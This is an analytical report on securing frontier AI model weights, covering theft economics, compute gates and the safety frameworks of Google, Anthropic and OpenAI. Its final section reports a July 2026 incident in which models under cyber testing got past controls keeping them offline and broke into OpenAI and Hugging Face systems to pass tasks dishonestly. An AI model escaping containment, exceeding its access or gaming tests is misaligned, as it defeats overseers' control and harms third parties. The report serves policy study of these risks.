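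Google's argument fails for a developer that is clearly ahead. Nobody can steal an equivalent model from a competitor that does not have one, so the leader's security matters for as long as its lead lasts, even if its competitors' security is weaker. A compute gate mostly deals with this situation, because the next training run often aims to produce a model better than any that exists. Google's statement is a good argument for a common rule, but it does not justify the company with the best model waiting for one.

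### What makes weights worth stealing

Google justifies each security level partly by who would want to steal a model and why. A thief can save the cost of training, gain a lead over rivals, and use the model in ways that the developer's safeguards would have blocked.

The reported cost of training a model can understate how much a thief saves by stealing it. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported $5.6 million in computing costs for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out the earlier research and experiments, which a thief also avoids. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate of around $1.6 billion for the company's total spending on servers, but a thief would not avoid all spending on hardware, because it still needs chips to run the stolen model. It also saves nothing on a model it would never have tried to build.

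For a rival state or company, the months of lead may be worth more than the money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for leading models grows roughly fivefold a year and that methods improve threefold. Together, these increase effective compute, the amount of training a model would have needed with the older methods, fifteenfold a year. At that rate, a three-month lead equals about a doubling of effective compute, and six and a half months slightly more than a quadrupling. The thief could also learn some of the developer's methods from the weights, which would help it build its own next model.

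The uses of a stolen model that safeguards would have blocked are the hardest to price. An intelligence service might value a model that finds software flaws at what it now spends on finding them, but a group planning a biological attack may not expect to make any money. The thief's gain can also be tiny compared with everyone else's losses, so a price that predicts who will attempt a theft is a poor guide to how hard society should work to prevent it.

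### What a thief could get without stealing weights

Stolen weights are worth less to a thief that can easily get a substitute, and the easiest substitute is an open-weight model. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A thief that steals a newly released model therefore gets, on average, capabilities it could have downloaded a few months later.

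Those figures compare publicly available models, but the most attractive target for theft is often a model that has not been released. If a developer uses a model internally for four months before releasing it, someone who steals it on the first day has it about seven months before an open-weight model matches it, assuming the three-month gap holds. Averages across benchmarks can also hide an ability that no open-weight model has.

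Distillation is a partial substitute for stealing a model's weights. In September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned about it. The copier needs a model of its own to train, enough computing power, and many answers from the original. Collecting those answers gives the developer a chance to notice and close the accounts. An outsider cannot distill a model that the developer keeps to itself, so distillation reduces the value of stealing a released model much more than the value of stealing an unreleased one.

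Stolen research ideas take longer to exploit than stolen weights, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief can apply them to several generations of its own models. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that made language models much more useful. Someone who had stolen it before publication could have improved every model they trained afterward, though the theft alone would not have given them a working model. A thief without the resources to exploit such a method could sell it to someone who has them.

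Other methods need few resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out techniques for post-training and for getting more out of a finished model, which a small team could apply to an open-weight model. For such a team, an open-weight model combined with a stolen technique might be nearly as good as stolen weights. This limits what weight security can achieve, because some attackers will try to steal the methods instead when weights become hard to steal.

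After these deductions, a thief may gain little from stealing a model that has been on sale for a year. The gain is largest when the model is unreleased, has an ability no downloadable model has, and is stolen by someone with the chips to run it. The gain shrinks as other developers catch up. A limit on outgoing data is therefore useful if copying the weights takes longer than the developer's lead lasts, even if it doesn't take decades. A developer might reasonably relax its protection of an old model that open-weight models have overtaken.

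### When theft pays

Let *G* be the gain from stolen weights beyond what substitutes would provide, *C* the cost of one attempt, and *p* its chance of success. The attempt is profitable on average if *p* × *G* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*G*.

Suppose that the weights are worth $5 billion to a state and that each attempt to steal them costs $50 million. The state would break even if its chance of success were $50 million divided by $5 billion, or 1 percent. A state that expects to succeed once in 50 attempts would spend an average of $2.5 billion per success and gain $2.5 billion after costs. Security would have to push the chance of success below 1 percent to make theft unprofitable.

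The result changes greatly with other figures. The table below uses three invented values for the weights. The $10 million and $1 billion columns use the largest budgets that RAND assumes for its two strongest classes of attacker, OC4 and OC5.

| Net value to the thief (illustrative) | Attempt costs $10 million | Attempt costs $50 million | Attempt costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 2% | 10% | Never pays |
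| $5 billion | 0.2% | 1% | 20% |
| $50 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% | 2% |

Theft is easier to deter when there are good substitutes for the stolen weights. If open-weight models and distillation cut the weights' net value to a thief from $5 billion to $500 million, the break-even chance of success for a $50 million attempt rises from 1 to 10 percent. Defenses that rule out every cheap method of attack also help, because they force the attacker to spend more. If only attacks costing billions of dollars had any chance of success, a thief who values the weights at $5 billion might be deterred.

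This seems unreliable for the most valuable models. A state that sees AI as decisive for its military power may value a model at far more than $5 billion, or may not put a dollar value on it at all.

A reviewer also could not easily confirm that an attacker's chance of success was below 1 percent. If a test team made 100 independent attempts and failed every time, the true chance could still be as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it was below 1 percent would take about 300 straight failures, and no developer could arrange that many realistic state-level operations against itself. Even if one could, the result would apply only to attackers no better than the testers.

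Whoever sets a gate for a valuable model therefore has to assume that capable states will try to steal it, and choose the security level by deciding what probability of theft is tolerable given the harm that would follow. They cannot choose it by working out when theft becomes unprofitable.

### Choosing a tolerable probability

How high a probability of theft is acceptable depends on the harm the theft would cause. Suppose, again for illustration, that the theft of a certain model would cause $1 trillion of damage worldwide, and that better security would cut the chance of theft from 20 to 10 percent. The improvement would reduce expected damage by $100 billion, well above the tens of billions that Nevo estimates for full-scale SL5 data centers. If the damage were only $50 billion, the same improvement would be worth $5 billion, and the data centers would be a poor investment.

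The tolerable probability of theft has to cover the whole period in which a model is worth stealing, because attackers can try repeatedly. If they make *n* independent attempts, each with chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so 50 attempts at 1 percent each give 39 percent. To keep the total at 10 percent, a developer must hold the chance per attempt to about 1 percent if it expects ten attempts, or about 0.2 percent if it expects 50.

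Real attempts are not independent. A failed attack may alert the developer, who then repairs the weakness. But an attacker also learns from failure, and a hidden flaw can expose the weights to every state that knows of it. Several states may try at once, and the developer cannot count the attempts it never detects. The formula is still useful because it shows why a claim that a system can likely stop an attack is incomplete without the number of attacks and the length of time.

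Google's framework contains no such figure. Its levels use RAND's descriptions of which attackers a system should likely stop, and Google weighs the damage from theft against the harm to innovation without quantifying either. That is understandable given how uncertain the estimates are, but it means two reviewers could apply the framework to the same model and disagree without discovering why.

### A stricter standard for AI that speeds up AI research

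A proposal discussed among AI safety researchers would have a developer reach SL5 by the time AI makes AI research ten times faster. Under this standard, the developer should have an 80 to 90 percent chance of preventing theft of the weights over two years, even if an attacker with the resources RAND classifies as OC5 makes the theft one of a leading state's top few cyber operations of the year.

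If that attacker made ten independent attempts in the two years, each could have only about a 1 to 2 percent chance of success. In the example of the $5 billion model, an attempt with a 2 percent chance would still be worth making, so a state may have good reason to try even against a developer that meets this demanding standard.

Google recommends SL4 for models that can fully automate a research team's work and SL3 for those that can substantially speed it up. The proposal asks for more. The difference matters because a thief that can use a stolen model to speed up its own research tenfold may soon have a better model than the one it stole, so developers can no longer count on stolen weights losing their value within months. For this reason, the proposal would soon afterward extend similar protection to research methods and to the developer's own computers, where an intruder could run the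 model without copying it. It also acknowledges that even SL5 may be insufficient once states make an unprecedented effort.

However, "ten times faster" is ambiguous. It could mean that AI methods improve ten times as quickly, or that AI does the work of ten times as many researchers while progress is limited by something else, such as computing power for experiments. In the second case, stolen weights would be less useful to a thief facing the same shortage. Whoever sets a gate would have to specify which meaning they intend and how to measure it, and Google faces a similar problem with "substantially accelerating". For its AI research thresholds, Google may use evidence of its own progress as well as tests of the model. This is reasonable, but outsiders would need access to that evidence to check the result.

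A more basic criticism is that no set of measures would give an 80 percent chance of protecting a file in daily use from a top-priority state operation for two years. On this view, companies would also never accept the isolation and supply chain controls that even a serious attempt would require, and would instead adopt something weaker and call it SL5. RAND's experts were divided on the same question, so the criticism cannot be dismissed. If it is correct, a developer has to choose between not training the model and preparing for its theft, for example by strengthening society's defenses in advance, and a gate that accepted a nominal SL5 would hide that choice.

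### Developers who publish their weights

Weight security seems irrelevant to a developer that plans to release its weights. Requiring it as a condition for training could be pointless, because the developer would protect the weights for some months and then post them online. The requirement could instead be hostile to open-weight developers, if they could keep meeting it only by never publishing. They might also suspect that their closed competitors favored the rule for commercial reasons.

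The security requirement is still useful before a model's weights are published. A developer does not know whether a model is safe to publish until it has tested the model, and if someone steals a late checkpoint, the developer can no longer choose to withhold it. Google's recommendations also cover unauthorized modification of weights, which matters because a hidden change to a popular open-weight model would reach everyone who downloaded it.

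A gate can treat publication of a model's weights as a theft with a probability of 100 percent. If the harm would be tolerable with the weights available to everyone, the developer can publish them, and requiring strong security for the same model at another company would make little sense. If the harm would not be tolerable, publishing is at least as bad as losing the weights to a thief. Such a gate restricts open release only for models whose theft would also be unacceptable under its rules, and most models would be unaffected.

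Google's exceptions partly follow this reasoning. It may accept less security when comparable models are already public, since there is little left to protect, and the EU's code of practice also has an exemption tied to open-weight models. Google's exception for cases where the benefits of open release outweigh the risks is looser. Open release has real benefits, such as wider access for researchers, but a company that wants to publish is poorly placed to weigh them against risks to other people. Under a gate, the reviewer would make that judgment.

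Google may treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models, which also creates a danger of a downward spiral. If every developer used that test, one with weak security would lower the requirement for all the rest, and one that published a dangerous model would remove it. A reviewer could limit this by counting only models that are available to attackers, and by ignoring other companies' poor security until it has led to a leak.

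The open-weight developers still have a strong argument that, as long as they are only three months behind and no rule restricts what they publish, strict security at the closed companies delays public access to a similar model by only roughly three months, or six to seven months in cybersecurity. Defenders can use that time to fix the software flaws that a new model finds. Defenses against biological weapons are much harder to build, so a few months may achieve very little there. Whether the delay justifies SL4 or SL5 depends on the same rule also covering the release of open-weight models with the same dangerous abilities, including those from other countries.

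## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Google's framework does not tie any requirement to the next training run. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went further in September 2023 by promising to pause development if its protections fell behind its models. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such framework published by an AI company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, reports that 11 other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic withdrew the promise in February 2026, for reasons that would count against any compute gate that binds only one company.

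### The promise of 2023

The first version of the policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level paired a range of capabilities with the protections Anthropic thought would keep the risk of catastrophe acceptable. If a model was about to reach the next level before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause both development and deployment.

To notice this in time, Anthropic had to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold buffer in scale before the next level. Anthropic admitted on its policy page (2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and not designed the tests in one field to establish the buffer. It judged the added risk minimal. In October 2024, version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the buffer because Anthropic did not think the science of testing was mature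 enough to support a precise figure.

The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace to a footnote that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0 made the exception much broader, letting Anthropic lower its protections if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

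### The clause on pausing a training run

The 2024 and 2025 versions turned the promise into a procedure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed four capability thresholds. Two required ASL-3 security: a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons, and a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The other two, a model that could substantially help state weapons programs and one that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, required ASL-4 protections, which Anthropic never clearly defined. All its models at the time had the weaker ASL-2 protections.

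Anthropic promised not to train another model of equal or greater capability if a model needed ASL-3 security that the company could not immediately provide. Staff would compare the new model with the old one during pre-training. If the new one caught up, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". Anthropic measured capability in effective compute, so a training run could start and continue until its effective compute matched the older model's.

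Anthropic could restart the training run once its security was sufficient, because a footnote let it continue training even if its misuse safeguards were not ready. This is the order argued for at the start of this report, with security before misuse safeguards.

The clause was still weaker than a compute gate. It took effect only after Anthropic had found that an existing model needed ASL-3, so the first dangerous model could complete most or all of its training under ASL-2 security. Anthropic had to run comprehensive tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements, whichever came first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and at that rate a fourfold increase takes about six months. If a model was just below a threshold, Anthropic could run the next tests after a smaller increase, but it did not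 have to.

Anthropic also had ways to avoid a pause. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance as ASL-3 but were quicker to set up, such as keeping the weights on an isolated, single-purpose network. If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic would delete the weights, though it expected to do this rarely. The same two people decided whether the company had met the standard, and no outsider had to agree. They then informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

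### The first use of ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time, to its new model Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a CBRN weapon, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. Under version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It also had to check that the model did not need ASL-4.

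This rule is a sensible response to the limits of capability tests, since waiting for proof of danger may delay protections too long. However, it means a developer sometimes adopts protections that a model does not need. Anthropic expected this, and noted that there might be a substantial period in which it could not exclude the risk even though models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

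Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 security in October 2024. Nobody would keep permanent access to the weights. Employees would need a reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval to get temporary access. Researchers would work through tools that did not expose the weights directly. The company would also plant fake weights to catch intruders and search its offices for listening devices. Several of these measures resemble RAND's list for SL3.

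Anthropic had the protections ready when it released the model, so it did not need to pause any training. The episode therefore tested whether Anthropic would strengthen its protections, but not whether it would stop training. It does suggest that the rule had some effect. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the later rewrite of the policy, emphasized how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken. Anthropic considers the policy a successful "forcing function", meaning a deadline that made different teams cooperate.

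However, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026. A reviewer who had checked every route to the model in May 2025 might have found the gap 11 months sooner.

### Removing insiders from the standard

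Version 2.2 took effect on May 14, 2025, days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and changed which attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard covered activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programs that attack many targets with known methods. It excluded state programs that specifically target Anthropic, along with about ten other groups with state-level resources. The covered attackers correspond roughly to OC3 plus the least determined part of OC4 on RAND's scale.

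The standard also required protection against theft by employees, with an exception. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, and defined them by their access instead of their skill, as employees who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore had to stop only employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

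Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), whose change log covers the earlier versions, gives the company's reasons. For CBRN weapons, Anthropic worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft of the weights. It added that so few employees could steal the weights that they did not change the risk much. For the threshold on automating research, it worried about AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which does not require stealing the weights.

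The argument about CBRN weapons is weaker than it looks, because one employee who steals the weights and publishes them gives everyone a model without safeguards. Anthropic cannot fix this afterward the way it can fix a jailbreak. The risk depends on whether any employee with access would do this, and the number with access is not public. The exception might be tolerable if Anthropic followed RAND's suggestion of allowing at most 20 people to copy the weights, but it would be much more serious if hundreds could request access. Both RAND's SL3 and Google's SL2+ are meant to deal with insiders.

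Critics objected mainly to the timing. They argued that Anthropic had lowered the standard just before it had to meet it, and that a safety policy is worth little if a company can do that. Defenders replied that attackers outside the standard still counted as threats, and that Anthropic would treat a theft by an employee as a serious incident. They also pointed out that the standard still covers partner companies' staff who can physically reach the machines but have no permission to use the weights.

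Anthropic announced and explained the change, and the new wording may describe its defenses more accurately. But outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the old standard, and Anthropic both set the standard and judged its own compliance. An outside reviewer could have set the standard in advance and required a separate decision for any change made shortly before a release.

### Version 3 separates plans from recommendations

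On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Four small revisions followed. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and appears to have still been the newest version in mid-November.

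| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Security recommended for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the worst threats | Roughly SL4 |
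| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Report on the models' abilities, monitoring and risk | No level; internal restrictions, code review and monitoring |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up the work of large research teams | Ambitious security research, full records of AI development, and better tests of models and safeguards | Roughly SL4 |

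The change matters most for the last threshold. Under version 2.2, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop theft by states. Anthropic now recommends similar security for the industry but commits itself only to research projects and monitoring. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong protections and could lower them if competitors had none, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not reduce any protection already in place.

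Anthropic's wording on SL4 is also hard to reconcile with RAND's. Anthropic says that, for automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that stolen weights will not make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if top-tier states back the thieves. It expects this to require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but only SL5 is meant to withstand those states' top-priority operations. Google's recommendation of SL4 for a similar model has the same problem. Williams and Freund report that Karnofsky does not think SL5 is currently possible, which may explain the mismatch. If so, Anthropic is recommending the best security available, which may not be enough for its goal.

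### Arguments in place of lists

Earlier versions of the policy listed the protections that each level required. Version 3 instead calls for a developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not cause a catastrophe, and specifies which attackers the argument must consider. Anthropic had found that a list of controls for future models was "overly rigid". RAND's similar caution about its own lists gives this view some support.

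The drawback is that someone has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments of all leading developers. Until they do, Anthropic's executives judge the company's own arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a promise to make a good argument means little if the company also decides what counts as good. He concludes that the policy contains almost no meaningful commitments about which models to release.

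Version 3 partly makes up for this with more disclosure. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its released models and some internal ones, explaining why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must show the full text to at least 200 employees and, under some conditions, to an outside reviewer. The board and the trust must both approve any decision that Anthropic justifies mainly by saying that other companies' models are just as dangerous. These rules make it harder to hide a dangerous decision, but they do not prevent Anthropic from making one.

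### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic gives a collective-action problem as its reason for dropping the promise to pause. In such a problem, everyone would be better off if all acted together, but each may lose by acting alone. The argument has five steps:

1. The risk to society depends on all developers' models together, not on one company's.
2. Suppose one developer stops to build protections while the others continue without them.
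3. The developer that stopped falls behind, so the least careful developers set the pace.
4. It also loses the ability to do safety research on the best models, and its influence over the industry.
5. The world may then be less safe than if it had continued, so no developer should promise to stop regardless of what the others do.

The first step is sound. In the earlier example of five developers, one company's much better security reduced the overall chance of theft only slightly. Since that is still a reduction, the case for carrying on depends on the third and fourth steps, the claims that stopping does harm as well as achieving little.

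The harm from a pause depends on its length. In three months, an equal competitor would get ahead by about one doubling of effective compute. A developer might recover from that, and three months may be enough to complete protections that are nearly ready. A pause of several years to wait for new buildings and chips would probably end its role as a leading developer. The argument against waiting for SL5 is therefore much stronger than the argument against a short pause for something like ASL-3, but Anthropic dropped its commitment to both kinds of pause.

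The argument also assumes that competitors would not react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have credibly signaled that the risks were serious, and could have prompted governments and other companies to act. OpenAI's training pause six months later shows that a company can hold back its largest run without a rule that binds its competitors. Every developer can also use the same reasoning, and if each continues because the others would, none stops, even if all would prefer to. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's decision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, many of which they modeled on Anthropic's.

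Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year, partly because he thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. One possible distortion is that a company has a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if it must then pause. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this was increasingly difficult to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Nothing suggests that the decision was dishonest, but a company should not have to judge its own model this way. An outside reviewer could decide instead, which would remove the conflict of interest and keep the pause.

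Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to the new policy but came to see it more favorably. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it openly. They prefer the last because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they consider honesty better than a promise it would not keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for safety work or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

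The case for honesty is reasonable, but it counts only against promises that nobody enforces, not against a compute gate that applies to every leading developer, which would solve the problem Anthropic describes. Nor is it a reason for a company that continues training to accept weak security in the meantime. Better security slows research and costs money, so it has some of the same competitive disadvantages as a pause, but they are smaller.

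### When Anthropic would still delay

Appendix A of the policy lists the situations in which Anthropic will still delay development. They apply to "highly capable" models, Anthropic's term for models that have crossed the threshold for automated research.

In one case, Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The collective-action argument doesn't apply here, because a leader can slow down without letting a less careful developer take over. But the obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A developer three months ahead would therefore delay for about three months at most, and SL4 may take much longer to build.

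In the other situation, every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can make a strong safety argument of its own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protections, delaying if necessary. A single careless competitor would release Anthropic from this obligation. If several companies adopted the same rule and each waited for evidence about the others, they might all wait forever. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to copy any clearly better protection that a competitor has adopted at a similar or lower cost, but it will not necessarily delay for this.

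Both obligations depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic acknowledges in the policy it usually will not have. Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay when it is uncertain about competitors. This reverses the rule it applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, when uncertainty about a model meant stronger protections. Version 3.1 made explicit that Anthropic may still choose to delay. In version 3.4, Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations.

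### Security goals met and missed

Anthropic now sets public goals for its own security instead of requirements. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) gives each goal a date, and the company promises to grade its progress openly. Anthropic does not regard the goals as hard commitments.

| Security goal | Target date | State on October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security projects | April 1, 2026 | Complete by April 2, with two projects |
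| Prototype of research under extreme security, with a list of the controls needed | May 15, 2026, later moved to September 30 | Broadly achieved, but with little work on physical security |
| A way to check which weights produced an answer | September 30, 2026 | Working prototype |
| Full records of important AI development work, with AI searching them for threats | January 1, 2027 | Under way |
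| A strong majority of a long list of security improvements | July 1, 2027 | Under way, with two areas added |

Anthropic postponed the prototype because it wanted the same staff to work on the long list of improvements. That may well have been the right choice, since an attacker needs only one weak point. In May 2026 it also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). By October it was planning to run some models in isolated environments in the near future and had begun using some of the prototype's controls. Running some models in isolation would be a modest step toward the draft SL5 standard, under which developers would also train their most sensitive models in isolation.

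The missing physical security matters because states have their greatest advantage there. Anthropic has since added the physical security of data centers to its goals for July 2027, as it is building its own. It met a separate goal on testing its misuse safeguards almost three months early.

Readers can follow the roadmap's dates more easily than its substance. Anthropic redacts parts of the roadmap so that attackers do not learn about its defenses, and it decides for itself whether it has "broadly achieved" a goal. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes weight security among the barriers against harm by the company's own models. The policy requires these reports to discuss any goals the company has missed. None of the goals commits Anthropic to reaching a RAND security level by a certain date, so a reviewer could not use them to decide whether Anthropic is secure enough for its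 next training run.

### Crossing the research threshold in November 2026

In its October 2026 roadmap, Anthropic anticipated that AI could reach the threshold of automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expected to have reached most of its goals by then. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic stated in a November 10 filing for its stock market listing that it had already met this threshold. METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

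A developer meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one year, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. Anthropic based its finding on expected progress and future models. It did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

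Anthropic was right to use a forecast for a gate that concerns the next model. In the same series of filings, Anthropic admitted that it had once noticed a significant acceleration only after the fact. But a forecast is hard to check, and Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

The finding puts Anthropic at the point where it recommends SL4 for the whole industry, but its own main security goal is due almost eight months later. Under version 2.2, a model at a comparable threshold would have needed at least ASL-4 security, and Anthropic would have had to restrict further scaling without it. Version 3.4 instead calls for the company's own plans in the table above and, if the conditions about competitors in Appendix A are met, a delay. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

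### Public criticism and a voluntary delay

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement against the company. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in the center's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that more than 1,000 people had signed it, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. They wrote that the statement highlights the company's risk-taking and the severe risks of its AI development.

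Such criticism does not refute the collective-action argument, since a company can take serious risks and still believe that others would take greater ones. But the argument is weaker for a developer at the front of the field, which sets the pace itself and cannot blame it entirely on less careful competitors. The sale of shares raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so Anthropic also has a large financial interest in believing that it should continue. That is a reason for someone else to judge the argument, even if it is right.

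Less than two weeks later, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its competitors. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that he also revealed a delay in training. In a September essay, he had called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up.

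The delay shows that Anthropic thinks it can slow down at least somewhat on its own, which fits the view that the collective-action argument is strongest against long pauses. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time to negotiate one, and resume only if the talks failed.

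The delay in training matters more for weight security than the pause in releases, because a thief can still steal the weights of an unreleased model.

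## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

Three months before Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run until it had better protections. It wanted to stop its own models from breaking out of the computers on which it trained and tested them, as some had done in July 2026. Few of the protections were mainly meant to prevent theft of model weights.

### The rule for High and Critical models

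The rule behind the decision comes from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025. The framework deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research.

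OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases a known danger, while one at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented danger. For cyberattacks, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

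The threshold a model reaches determines when its protections must be ready. A model at the High threshold needs security controls during development, but it needs misuse safeguards only before outsiders can use it. If it reaches High for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, OpenAI must also guard against misalignment, in which the model acts against its developer's intentions, before using it internally on a large scale. A model at the Critical threshold needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

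OpenAI lists the security practices it requires for High models. Employees may access only the systems they need for their jobs, several people should approve changes to critical infrastructure, staff watch for intrusions around the clock, and outside auditors regularly check the controls. OpenAI does not mention RAND's levels in this list or specify which attackers the controls should stop.

The framework has no list for Critical models. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The sensible reading is that these protections must also exist and work, since other passages require safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. Read literally, though, the halt could end once OpenAI had written the standard, before it had built anything. The framework also does not define "sufficiently".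 When version 2 appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the framework's sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

OpenAI's chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. A board committee can review the decision and the full board can reverse it, but no one outside the company has to approve it.

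OpenAI may also lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a competitor has developed or released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. This exception is narrower than the one Anthropic adopted in 2024, and OpenAI did not invoke it when it announced the pause.

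### The July incident and the threat from inside

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to do this. They were mainly looking for ways to pass test tasks they could not solve honestly. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

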